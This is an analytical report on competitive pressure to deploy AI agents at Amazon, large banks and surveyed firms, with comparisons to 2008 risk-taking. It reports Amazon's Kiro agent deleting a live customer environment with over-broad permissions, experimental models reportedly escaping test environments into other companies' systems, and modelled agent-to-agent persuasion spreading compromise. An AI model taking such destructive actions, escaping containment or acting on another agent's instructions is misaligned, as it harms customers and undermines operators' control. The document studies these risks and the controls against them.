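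In November 2025 Amazon told its engineers that it did not plan to support additional outside AI coding tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). It wanted them to use Kiro, its in-house tool, and help improve it. Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* reports that many engineers kept asking for rivals' tools and that Amazon eventually gave in.

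Amazon also set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. A developer could count toward this modest target by asking an AI tool one question a week, without letting an agent change a live system.

### The 13-hour disruption

The *Financial Times* first reported the disruption on 20 February 2026. Its sources dated it to mid-December, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, and Amazon's reply also dated it to "last December". American Banker's *Pressure, FOMO*, an article about AI at banks, wrongly calls it an "April glitch". April 2026 came after the first report, and Amazon had not yet launched Kiro in April 2025.

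Engineers had asked Kiro to make changes to Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending. The first reports describe the task only as "certain changes". According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the servers, settings and software that a service runs on. Rebuilding one from scratch can be a sensible way to repair a test system that nobody is using, but customers were using this one. They lost the service for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China.

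Two checks could have prevented this. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had let Kiro proceed without asking. AWS engineers would also usually have needed a second person's approval, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that nobody gave it in this case.

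Kiro was able to delete the environment because it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than expected. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions, according to Futurism.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. So the earlier second approval was probably a custom that Amazon's systems did not enforce.

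### Whether the AI was at fault

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem.

A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that at least two outages had occurred after engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Several employees said that one, separate from the December disruption, involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon agrees that the December disruption was small, but called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It has not published its internal report on the December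 disruption, and outsiders cannot check either account.

Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, since Kiro could not have deleted anything without them. But Kiro also had to choose deletion, and a person could have made the same mistake but may have been less likely to. Nobody has published the real error rates, but suppose an engineer with excessive permissions wrongly deletes a live system once in 100,000 tasks, and an agent with the same permissions does so once in 10,000. Correcting the permissions would prevent both mistakes. Until then, handing the work to agents would mean ten times as many outages, or thirty times as many if the agents also did three times as many tasks.

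Amazon and its staff also both had reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a reason to blame a setting rather than the product. Its staff had just been through two rounds of layoffs that cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026.

A company that deploys an agent is responsible for deciding what the agent may do without approval. If Amazon gave Kiro too much access, it deployed Kiro badly, regardless of the quality of the software. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, made a similar point that July when he told Fortune (2026) that companies cannot excuse themselves to a regulator by saying that "AI made a mistake".

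### The outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early March. NDTV gives details of two of them, based on internal documents that Business Insider obtained.

| Date | What customers experienced | Lost orders | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Wrong delivery times at checkout | 120,000 | Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed |
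| 5 March | About six hours without checkout, prices or account details | 6.3 million | Someone made a change without the formal documentation and approval process |

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If this was the 2 March incident, it was not a failure by an AI agent, since a person read the advice and acted on it.

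Some news coverage also blamed AI tools for the much larger outage on 5 March. Amazon disputes this. According to its internal documents, as reported by NDTV, a change that skipped the approval process caused the outage. That supports Amazon's argument that its problem was weak control over changes, whether people or AI made them. The skipped approval was similar to the check that was missing in December.

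Other documents fit Amazon's account less well. A paper prepared for a 10 March meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. They might have done so to correct a mistake or to avoid embarrassment. But Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shopping site's technology, acknowledged in a note to staff that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established.

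Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers changing those systems had to get two people to review their work, record the change in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforced Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

Reporters and Amazon disagreed about whether the new rules were aimed at AI. Tom's Hardware reported that senior engineers now had to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, the company also said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. The denial is consistent with the reset if the reset applied to all changes to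 the critical systems, with or without AI.

### Did Amazon pass its own risk tolerance?

Of the three signs that a firm has exceeded its own risk tolerance, the closest match at Amazon is a broken written limit. The change on 5 March bypassed a formal approval process, and the one in December lacked the usual second approval. But engineers seem to have skipped these checks case by case, whereas Lehman's most senior executives decided to stop enforcing a cap because it was making them lose deals. No such decision by Amazon's leaders has come to light, and they responded to the outages by tightening the rules.

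Treadwell's admission about safeguards suggests a different problem from breaking existing limits. Amazon had put the tools into wide use before deciding what limits they needed. Lehman did something similar when it provided bridge equity for buyouts without ever capping it.

The admission is also the closest thing to a leader privately calling the risk too high. But Treadwell made it after the outages, while announcing new controls, whereas Mozilo at Countrywide wrote his warnings while the company kept making the loans that worried him. As for the third sign, none of the coverage mentions Amazon asking a regulator, or anyone else outside the company, to limit what companies let coding agents do.

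### The weak link to competition

The usage target, the push to adopt Kiro and the missing approvals are all documented. That rivalry caused any of them is an inference.

AWS was under pressure. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon’s AWS Shows Signs of Weakness as Rivals Charge Ahead* (2025) described the business as struggling two months before the Kiro disruption. People Matters' *Amazon memo reveals push for employees to use only Kiro* presented the November memo as an attempt to catch up with faster competitors, but that was the reporter's interpretation. The competition was also over selling coding tools. A company that makes an agent has reason to use it widely to improve it and impress customers, but a bank renting the same agent does not.

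Amazon's leaders talked more about speed than about competitors, and the advantages they described could appeal to a company even without rivals. After the October layoffs, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the company had grown too fast during the pandemic and needed to be "lean" and "move fast". Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice-president for agentic AI, emphasised to GeekWire that the new tools made it much easier to build a working demonstration of an idea.

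The clearest sign of a fear of falling behind was an October 2026 memo from Amazon's senior engineers, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They told colleagues to learn to use AI "or we risk being left behind", and worried about freezing Amazon's methods "while the world moves on without us". But they wrote this ten months after the December disruption, and they were urging engineers to learn new skills, not to drop safety checks. According to Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, they also told engineers that if AI did not help with their work, they should report that as a finding and not treat it as a failing.

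Some of the haste may have come from incentives inside Amazon rather than from competition. In June 2026 an internal leaderboard ranked staff by how much they used Kiro, and some staff gave agents pointless tasks to raise their rank. Amazon shut the leaderboard down, saying it had never been an approved tool, and Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". In the October memo the senior engineers called measures of AI use "deeply flawed", but recommended using them with care because they had tracked useful output well so far. Such measures resemble the premium in Tenev's model of untested tools because they reward employees for using a tool whether or not anyone has checked it.

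Lukasz Olejnik, an outside cybersecurity researcher, told Fortune (2026) that AI deployment "can't be stopped" because everybody was going to do it, and objected only to speed for its own sake. Prince spoke about buyout lending in similar terms, but he was explaining his own bank's decisions rather than commenting on other people's. No published memo or statement shows Amazon loosening a check because a competitor had done so. Competition is a plausible reason for Amazon's hurry, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for Lehman or Fannie Mae.

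### How quickly Amazon could add controls

Amazon planned the March reset within a week of its worst outage. Lehman's chief executive saw in May 2007 how much the firm's buyout loans could lose, but Lehman kept making new commitments until August. A bank generally has to provide a loan it has promised, whereas a company can take away an agent's permissions in minutes, and usually nobody outside has a right to object.

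Amazon also acted without waiting for its competitors to do the same, so it could be at least somewhat cautious despite competition. But it had a strong reason to act, because the outages were losing it orders within hours. The reset was also limited to its most important shopping systems and to three months.

Such controls are harder to keep than to add. Suppose 100 engineers each make ten changes a week, and every change needs two reviewers for half an hour each. Reviewing takes 1,000 hours a week, a quarter of the engineers' 4,000 working hours. If agents triple the number of changes, reviewing takes three-quarters of the engineers' time. Full review will then be very hard to restore at a company that has come to depend on the extra output or has cut staff because of it.

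Amazon kept expanding its use of agents. In August 2026 it released Kiro Crew, which lets coding agents investigate incidents and move software between systems without active supervision, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). In November, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reported that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of a new product. That product imitates AWS on a developer's own computer, so a mistake in it should do less harm than one in a live service.

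At least one AWS team has given its agent much narrower powers than Kiro had in December. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the live systems behind Kiro. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes for an engineer to act on. About 97% of the agent's actions only read information, and its access to the AWS accounts is read-only, so it could not delete an environment there even if it judged that to be the best solution. The agent is still useful with most of its powers limited to reading, because finding the cause of a fault mainly requires reading information.

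## Large banks' adoption of AI agents

Amazon sells the coding agent it uses, which gave it a reason to deploy it quickly that most companies lack. Large banks use AI mainly to run their own business, often with models from outside suppliers, so they are a better test of whether competition pushes companies that deploy AI to take more risk than they want. Most of the evidence on banks comes from anonymous staff, companies that sell to banks, and bank executives promoting their own projects.

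### What the banks have deployed

Bank of America spends about $14 billion a year on technology, including more than $4 billion on AI and other new initiatives, as Kell reports in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (2026). About 90% of its staff use an internal assistant, Erica for Employees. In summer 2026 the bank gave more than 18,000 customer service staff a newer tool, EricaAssist, which guides them during calls and has cut the average call by almost a minute. The bank's developers also use AI to write code.

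Citigroup's chief information officer, Brian Saluzzo, says 87% of the bank's employees have adopted Stylus, a tool that summarises, compares and translates documents. In April 2026 Citigroup introduced Citi Sky, an AI wealth adviser built with Google's technology.

These figures mostly describe assistants. Kell calls EricaAssist an agent, but it advises a person who decides what to tell the customer. Like Amazon's usage target, adoption figures do not measure how much the AI does on its own.

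Banks have started to give AI agents more responsibility. Almazora (2026) reported in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that major American banks were assigning agents work in trading, wealth management and treasury (cash management). Koren Maranca, Morgan Stanley's head of AI for wealth management, told Kell that the firm was moving towards systems in which several agents work together.

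JPMorgan tested eight agents that moved money between investments as markets changed. In simulations of past markets, they beat both a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). Such simulations put no money at risk, and they can overstate a language model's performance because its training text may describe how those markets turned out.

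Bank of America's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, has been more cautious about agents that act on their own than about assistants. He told Kell that a rise in incidents with such agents had vindicated him. The bank could be this cautious partly because it had plenty of other AI to show investors.

### How the pressure reaches engineers

Most of the largest American banks have given AI coding tools to nearly all their engineers, according to a vice-president at Lightrun, which sells debugging software. He told American Banker that JPMorgan tied AI use to performance reviews for its 65,000 engineers. Lightrun gains if banks worry about AI-written code, and American Banker quotes nobody at JPMorgan confirming the claim. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026), JPMorgan said on a July 2026 earnings call that it was advising staff to think twice about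 their AI use. A bank could both require engineers to use the tools and discourage wasteful use.

An unnamed former banker, now an executive at a technology company that works with banks, told American Banker that where banks had invested in AI companies, private equity firms were pushing the banks' directors to adopt technology that was "not ready for prime time". By his account, executives wanted an achievement to announce, hoping to lift the share price for a day. Technology teams then had to buy and use models that had not gone through the usual checks and testing.

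If he is right, some banks have exceeded their own risk tolerance, because their normal testing rules are part of how they limit risk. But American Banker's account of his remarks includes no specific bank, model or skipped test. The pressure he described also came from investors, though investors compare banks with one another, so a rival's announcement can still increase it. Keri Smith spoke more directly of "competitive pressure" and of anxiety about keeping up with suppliers that release something new almost every week. Smith leads the work on AI in banking at Accenture, which sells advice to banks that feel this anxiety.

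Researchers at Evident AI wrote that banks had promised investors billions of dollars in benefits that their current projects could not deliver, which increased the pressure to put tools into live use. Citigroup's leaders faced similar pressure from their own promises before 2008.

Some of the complaints come from anonymous posts online. One writer, who claimed to lead software development at a big bank, said colleagues were promising to finish six months of work in the next month. He said the team was releasing code that worked "only if you click the buttons in the right order", and that he was fixing code in his spare time. Another writer, on Reddit, said a large bank had made "embracing AI" a goal for the year. Nobody has confirmed that either writer works at a bank, and some employees dislike any new technology.

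The incentives they describe would nevertheless encourage carelessness. Errors in AI-written code can go unnoticed for weeks or months, so an engineer gets credit for speed long before anyone finds the fault. Traders before 2008 similarly collected bonuses on ten-year deals in the first year. A survey by Lightrun found that finance engineers spend 39% of their working hours fixing AI-generated code, but Lightrun sells debugging software and has an interest in a high figure.

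Other banks may be taking risks they are comfortable with. Smith said that some of the most successful banks had made "a conscious decision to move imperfectly" and correct mistakes as they went. She had also seen staff asking for more AI tools, so not all of the pressure comes from management.

### Banks that announce more than they deploy

Theo Lau, co-founder of the advisory firm Unconventional Ventures, told American Banker that banks were announcing more in press releases than they had put into use. She said some banks were moving at a good pace, but many more were "stuck in pilot purgatory". She agreed that banks felt pressure to keep up, but thought it mainly made them want to show that they were doing something.

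JPMorgan's results give her some support. Ducellier (2026) reports in *JPMorgan Chase* that the bank has deployed about 1,000 uses of AI, but only 5% have a "significant" impact. Accenture judged only 8% of banks to be front-runners with strong returns on AI. Gopalkrishnan, by contrast, said almost everything Bank of America had demonstrated a year earlier was now in wide use.

A press release is much safer than an untested agent, so a bank that only wants to look modern may never exceed its risk tolerance. But its announcement can mislead a rival into deploying an agent. In the stag hunt between two firms, a bank waits only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will wait. Suppose it starts out 75% sure, that banks which deploy always announce it, and that half of those still waiting make a similar announcement. When the bank sees its rival's announcement, the chance that the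 rival is really waiting falls to 0.375 ÷ 0.625, or 60%, so the bank deploys.

### New limits in autumn 2026

In October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts because of security risks (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). A week later Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that unvetted agents were already reaching accounts at American banks. Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had also restricted or blocked outside agents (Daly, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, 2026). The banks said they struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised what an agent was doing.

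Blocking AI agents that belong to customers or technology companies is weak evidence that a bank is restrained in deploying its own. Blocking them may also protect the bank from competitors that want to manage its customers' money.

A month later, several large and mid-sized banks were limiting their own agents too, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They were reacting to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into systems at other companies, including the AI start-up Hugging Face. The banks were separating agents from critical systems and giving them fewer credentials. One source said they were also limiting how long an agent could run and planning how to keep operating if they had to shut one down. Another said the Hugging Face incident had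 discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

These banks tightened their controls despite competition, but they did so after a public shock, when caution was easy to explain and other banks were doing the same. That fits Rajan's theory that banks retreat together after a shock. The new limits are therefore weak evidence of whether a bank could have held back alone a year earlier.

### Whether separate banks would fail together

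A faulty update to a shared model could start a correlated failure by making agents at many banks misjudge the same kinds of payments on the same morning. Banks could also share a less visible weakness if their customer service runs on different models but their engineers use the same coding agent.

The biggest banks do not all depend on one AI supplier. Citigroup built its wealth adviser with Google, while Morgan Stanley works with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But those relationships don't show how many critical tasks would stop if one model failed.

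Nagaraj and Lee model the danger by dividing the harm from each agent into parts:

harm = shared shock + λ × average harm from the other agents + the agent's own errors

The shared shock comes from a flaw in a model the agents share. λ measures how strongly agents respond to each other. At 0 they ignore each other, and as it approaches 1, harm by some leads to almost as much harm by the rest. In one example, an agent's own errors cause average harm of 0.15, and 3% of the time a shared shock adds 1. With thousands of agents, the individual errors average out, but the shock does not. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes, so average harm in those outcomes is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75.

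| Agents | Average harm | Average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, λ = 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Same model, λ = 0 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Same model, λ = 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.875 |
| Different models, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 under stress | 0.17 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the extra harm comes entirely from the rise in λ, so buying from different suppliers does not help. Separating agents into groups that don't influence each other helps only if stress hits the groups at different times, which is unlikely in a market-wide panic.

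The last row depends on the assumption that agents defer to each other more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee say no experiment has tested. They suggest testing it by giving agents less time, worse information or a larger penalty for being wrong alone. If λ does not change, this additional danger disappears, but the danger from a shared model remains.

Agents can also spread a problem by persuasion. A compromised agent might ask another to make a payment, and the second would do so with its own legitimate permissions. If each compromised agent passes the problem to an average of 0.8 others through shared passwords or tools, the outbreak dies out. If each also persuades an average of 0.4 others, the total rises to 1.2, and a large outbreak can reach 31% of all agents. This calculation assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the problem both ways. The controls that Reuters describes mostly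 block spread through shared passwords and tools, so a bank whose agents work together also needs to limit which agents can send each other instructions.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI has made banks more exposed to each other. In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) studied 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and concluded that the banking system was becoming "algorithmically coupled". But Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter if its filings mentioned generative AI, which is a poor measure if banks announce more than they deploy. The study also found that banks' profits were higher when similar-sized banks adopted AI, but this does not show that their systems would fail together.

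### An experiment on whether language models follow the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested how language models respond to other traders. They repeated an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

An asset was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader got a private signal about its value that was right 70% of the time, and could also see the price and all earlier trades. Traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Before each turn they stated what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, so the researchers could see whether the signal affected their decisions.

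In the first version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so traders always did best by following their private signals. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the market maker set the price on the assumption that there was probably no news about the asset, so the price moved too slowly and copying others could be profitable. After two purchases, the price would be about 58, but a trader with a bad signal should still have valued the asset at about 69, because the two buyers had probably received good signals. The models nevertheless followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals.

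The models sometimes followed their signals for poor reasons. They often ignored the information in earlier trades, and valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In the first version, this sometimes led them to trade against the crowd when they should have followed their signals. In the second, they never herded, though herding would have been the better choice in more than a third of decisions.

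Hansen and Lee then gave the models more guidance. They describe this as guiding the models to maximise profit, but they also told the models when herding was the best choice in theory. With this guidance, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, though herding was the best choice in 82%. Telling a model only to act as a professional trader who maximises profit changed little. A bank could not easily give its agents the more specific guidance, because nobody in a real market knows in advance when herding will be profitable.

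Another test shows more clearly how a shared model could cause a correlated failure. Hansen and Lee used red for good signals and green for bad ones, and explained this to the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, selling on good news and buying on bad. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well as before. If every bank had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all their agents would have made the same mistake without copying each other.

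The experiment is only partly reassuring. All four models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Each trader received its own signal, whereas agents at different banks may read the same news and independently reach the same conclusion. The experiment concerns herding in the agents' behaviour, so it cannot show whether banks copy each other's decisions to adopt agents.

### How the danger differs from 2008

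Borrowing made banks' mistakes in 2008 much more dangerous. If a bank buys $100 of securities with $97 of borrowed money and $3 from shareholders, a 3% fall in the securities' value wipes out the shareholders' stake. A coding or customer service agent can make expensive mistakes, but deploying it does not require a bank to borrow 30 times its own money.

Banks also relied on funding that could disappear quickly, such as the short-term debt behind $25 billion of Citigroup's mortgage securities. An AI agent needs no such funding, and a bank can usually switch it off. That is much harder if the bank has dismissed the people who used to do the work, so the backup plans that Reuters describes are important.

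The amounts at risk are harder to compare. Citigroup eventually wrote off $30 billion on mortgage securities, several times what Bank of America spends in a year on AI and other new initiatives. But an agent can lose far more than it cost to build. Suppose an agent approves 200 payments an hour, averaging $50,000 each. If it starts sending them all to the wrong accounts and nobody notices for three hours, the bank will have misdirected $30 million. The bank can reduce that risk by lowering the agent's payment limit or checking its work sooner.

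Capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, also helps less with some AI failures. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss, but no amount of capital can make leaked customer records private again. In their model, it is better to take away an agent's power to cause irreversible harm than to review its actions afterwards. Banks may restrict their agents too little even without pressure to deploy quickly, because each bank pays for its own precautions while other banks share the benefit.

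The danger would most resemble the danger in 2008 if banks let agents trade with borrowed money. If many agents sold the same securities at once, prices would fall, and other banks holding those securities would lose money even if they didn't use AI.

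## What firms report about bypassed AI controls and slower rollouts

Surveys cover hundreds or thousands of companies, while Amazon and the largest banks are only a handful. In some surveys, executives report whether their own firm has broken its AI rules. A broken rule is one sign that a firm has exceeded its own risk tolerance.

The most direct survey on bypassed AI controls and slower rollouts comes from EY, a large accounting and consulting firm. In September 2026, EY (2026) reported that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. According to a summary by an AI governance adviser, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), the respondents were 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion.

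### Rules that companies had and bypassed

Although 98% of the companies had a formal policy for governing AI, 47% of respondents said their company had bypassed its governance process. Three accounts of the survey give speed as the reason, but they word it differently. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* refers to "an urgent deployment", Neely refers to a deployment deadline, and Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, says the aim was to deploy AI faster. None of them mentions rivals, and a deadline can come from a customer's contract or a chief executive's promise to investors as well as from a competitor's launch.

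It is also unclear whether the 47% refers to all the companies or only to the 91% that were testing or using AI agents, but the difference is small. The first reading gives about 95 people, and the second gives about 86, or 43% of everyone surveyed. Sampling error matters more, since even a random sample of 202 could be off by about seven percentage points either way.

A bigger problem is that a single bypass is enough for a company to be counted as bypassing its process. Suppose every company has made 40 AI deployments and skipped its process at random in 1.6% of them. About 47% of the companies will have skipped it at least once. The survey would give the same result if 47% of companies ignored their rules every week and the rest always followed them. Companies that ignored their rules every week would resemble Lehman, whereas occasional lapses are more like those at Amazon. Some policies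 may also let a senior manager approve an exception in an emergency, which only some respondents might call a bypass.

The true figure could also be higher, because executives can report only the bypasses they know about. In the same survey, 26% said their company could not detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems. Roughly half of the companies with agents had not updated their governance for the risks agents bring. An agent at one of those companies could follow every rule and still take risks that the rules were not written to cover.

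Neely also reports that 36% of the companies had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. The totals don't show whether the bypasses contributed to these incidents, because anywhere from none to all of the companies with incidents could have bypassed their rules.

Among companies that put deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems. EY sells assurance, so this result helps its marketing. The figure is also less striking if one bad review is enough to count. A company that runs seven reviews, each with a 30% chance of finding a problem, has a 92% chance of finding at least one. Neely's more important point is that the reviews changed decisions about deployment at those companies.

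### Speed at technology companies

EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) describes an earlier poll, from January and February, of 500 business leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of these leaders, 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting.

The wording of the question probably inflated the 85% figure. Respondents could say either that their company prioritised speed and gradual improvement while managing risks as the technology developed, or that it prioritised "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". A company that tests its agents for three months, fixes the serious faults and then launches would probably choose the first option, because its testing is not exhaustive. The figure therefore probably includes careful companies as well as reckless ones.

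The leaders also reported that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. That is more worrying, especially since 70% of the leaders said their company used a centralised system to approve AI. But these projects might range from agents that change customer accounts to tools that draft meeting notes, and a company might sensibly let departments adopt the note-drafting tools without asking. In the previous year, 45% of the companies had a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data because employees used outside AI tools without authorisation.

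The poll's questions about "autonomous AI" are harder to interpret. EY defined it as AI that can perform "any intellectual task at or above human capability", which goes far beyond an agent that processes refunds. Almost all the leaders (97%) called pursuing such AI a high or essential priority for their long-term competitive strategy, but many may have been thinking of ordinary agents.

Half of the leaders EY surveyed said their head of AI governance or ethics could independently halt a project that failed the company's safety and ethical standards, even if it earned revenue. Another 42% said the board or chief executive would have to step in. Lehman's chief risk officer had no such final authority. Giving the governance leader this authority better protects a company against pressure to drop a limit, so long as the leader can use it without losing their job.

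In the same poll, 78% said adoption was outpacing their company's ability to manage the risks. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics got almost the same result from a broader group of 2,000 senior technology executives in 19 industries, surveyed between January and April 2026. According to EconoTimes, 77% of them said adoption was outpacing their governance capabilities, and only 11% felt fully prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy.

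These answers are a milder form of leaders admitting that the risk is too high. An executive may think the company needs better records of its AI systems without thinking any of those systems is too dangerous to use. Mozilo's private warnings at Countrywide were far more specific.

### Whether rivals caused the haste

TrendAI's survey comes closest to a direct question about rivals. TrendAI is the part of the security company Trend Micro that sells protection for AI systems. Its *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called those concerns "extreme" and said their company had overridden them to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. Sapio Research carried out the survey in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and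 Asia-Pacific, according to TrendAI's *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026).

If TrendAI meant one in seven of everyone surveyed, that is about 530 people. If it meant one in seven of those who felt pressure, that is about 350, or just under a tenth of the sample. Either way, hundreds of people described a company going ahead despite extreme concerns, partly to keep up with others.

The finding combines pressure from competitors with demand inside the company. A security manager who gave in because the sales department wanted a new tool would count the same as one who gave in because a rival had launched first. Leaders at some companies may also have believed the concerns were exaggerated.

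Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 senior business leaders in the United States in early 2026. They named competitors' moves as the biggest external pressure to adopt AI. This is good evidence that defensive adoption is common. But the ranking covers only external pressures, and motives inside the company, such as cutting costs, may matter more. A company that adopts AI because of its rivals can also still test it properly.

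*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. In the survey, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation for the company to stay competitive. That is easy to agree with, since few executives would say their company could move more slowly and still compete. Among those who agreed, 91% also wanted approval, monitoring and control to be more effective. Pogorelec concludes that the people who want to shorten the sign-off are the ones who don't trust it. But approval could become both faster and safer if, for example, automated tests replaced a committee that meets once a month and reads only the paperwork.

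A survey could better measure the influence of rivals with an experiment. All executives would read about the same half-tested agent, but a random half would be told that their main competitor had deployed a similar one, and the rest that it was waiting. If 55% of the first group and 40% of the second chose to deploy, the competitor's decision would have changed about 15% of the answers. Executives could then rate how risky the agent seemed. If the first group thought it safer, they might be treating the rival's choice as information. If they thought it equally risky but deployed it more often, they would be accepting more risk to keep up. Executives might still behave differently with real money and their own jobs at stake.

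### What the sponsors sell

Most of these surveys come from companies that profit when executives worry about AI governance. EY and Grant Thornton sell advice and audits, TrendAI sells security, and IBM sells software for governing AI. These companies can get results that help their sales without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions and which answers to put in the headline.

Broad categories can also make a result look more alarming. In Vanson Bourne's survey, more than half of respondents said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. But the survey counted process automation and predictive analytics as AI, and many companies let such software run unattended long before they had agents built on language models.

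The sponsors EY and IBM also have a reason not to exaggerate the risks, because they sell help with deploying AI and would lose business if clients became too frightened to use it. An EY executive quoted by EconoTimes said that moving quickly and governing AI properly "are not mutually exclusive", a view that serves EY's interest in selling help with both.

The close match between IBM's 77% and EY's 78% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two surveys asked different people different questions and both sponsors benefit from a high figure. EconoTimes rightly warns against comparing percentages across such surveys.

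### Signs that companies are holding back

Some surveys suggest that companies have become more cautious. The technology news site VentureBeat asks its readers whether they let AI agents change live systems without human review if automated tests approve the change. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at companies with agents said their company already allowed this for some changes or was building systems to allow it within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that this figure fell to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

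The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at companies that deployed agents. In a random sample of 118, the 56% could be off by about nine points either way. The fall is bigger than that, but the samples were not random, because VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to take part. Different people also answered each month.

Plumb checks one difference between the July and August groups, which is that people with the final say over buying AI rose from 44% to 53% of respondents. These buyers were more willing than others to allow unreviewed changes, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among the buyers alone, the share willing to allow them fell even further, from 88% to 61%.

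Other answers suggest that the two groups differed in ways this check would miss. The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents nearly doubled in a month, from 31% to 59%. Large companies rarely change their tools that quickly, so the August survey may have attracted different kinds of companies. Spending plans hardly changed. When asked which investment in reliability would grow most, 31% chose human review in July and 30% in August. Some companies probably became more cautious, but the real change may be much smaller than 19 points.

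They had reason to be cautious. Among respondents whose companies tested AI before release, 61% said that in the past year an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. A company that learns from such a failure can restore human review for its own benefit, whatever its competitors do.

In December 2026, EY (2026) reported that senior American leaders were willing to accept higher overheads and slower rollouts. Speed came first in its poll of technology companies earlier that year, but the December survey covered senior leaders more broadly and asked different questions, so the two do not show that anyone changed their mind. Telling a pollster that they accept a delay also does not commit leaders to one. The leaders' reasons were to protect their company's own data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier. A company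 gets much of the benefit of those precautions itself, so it has more reason to take them than to take precautions that mainly protect others.

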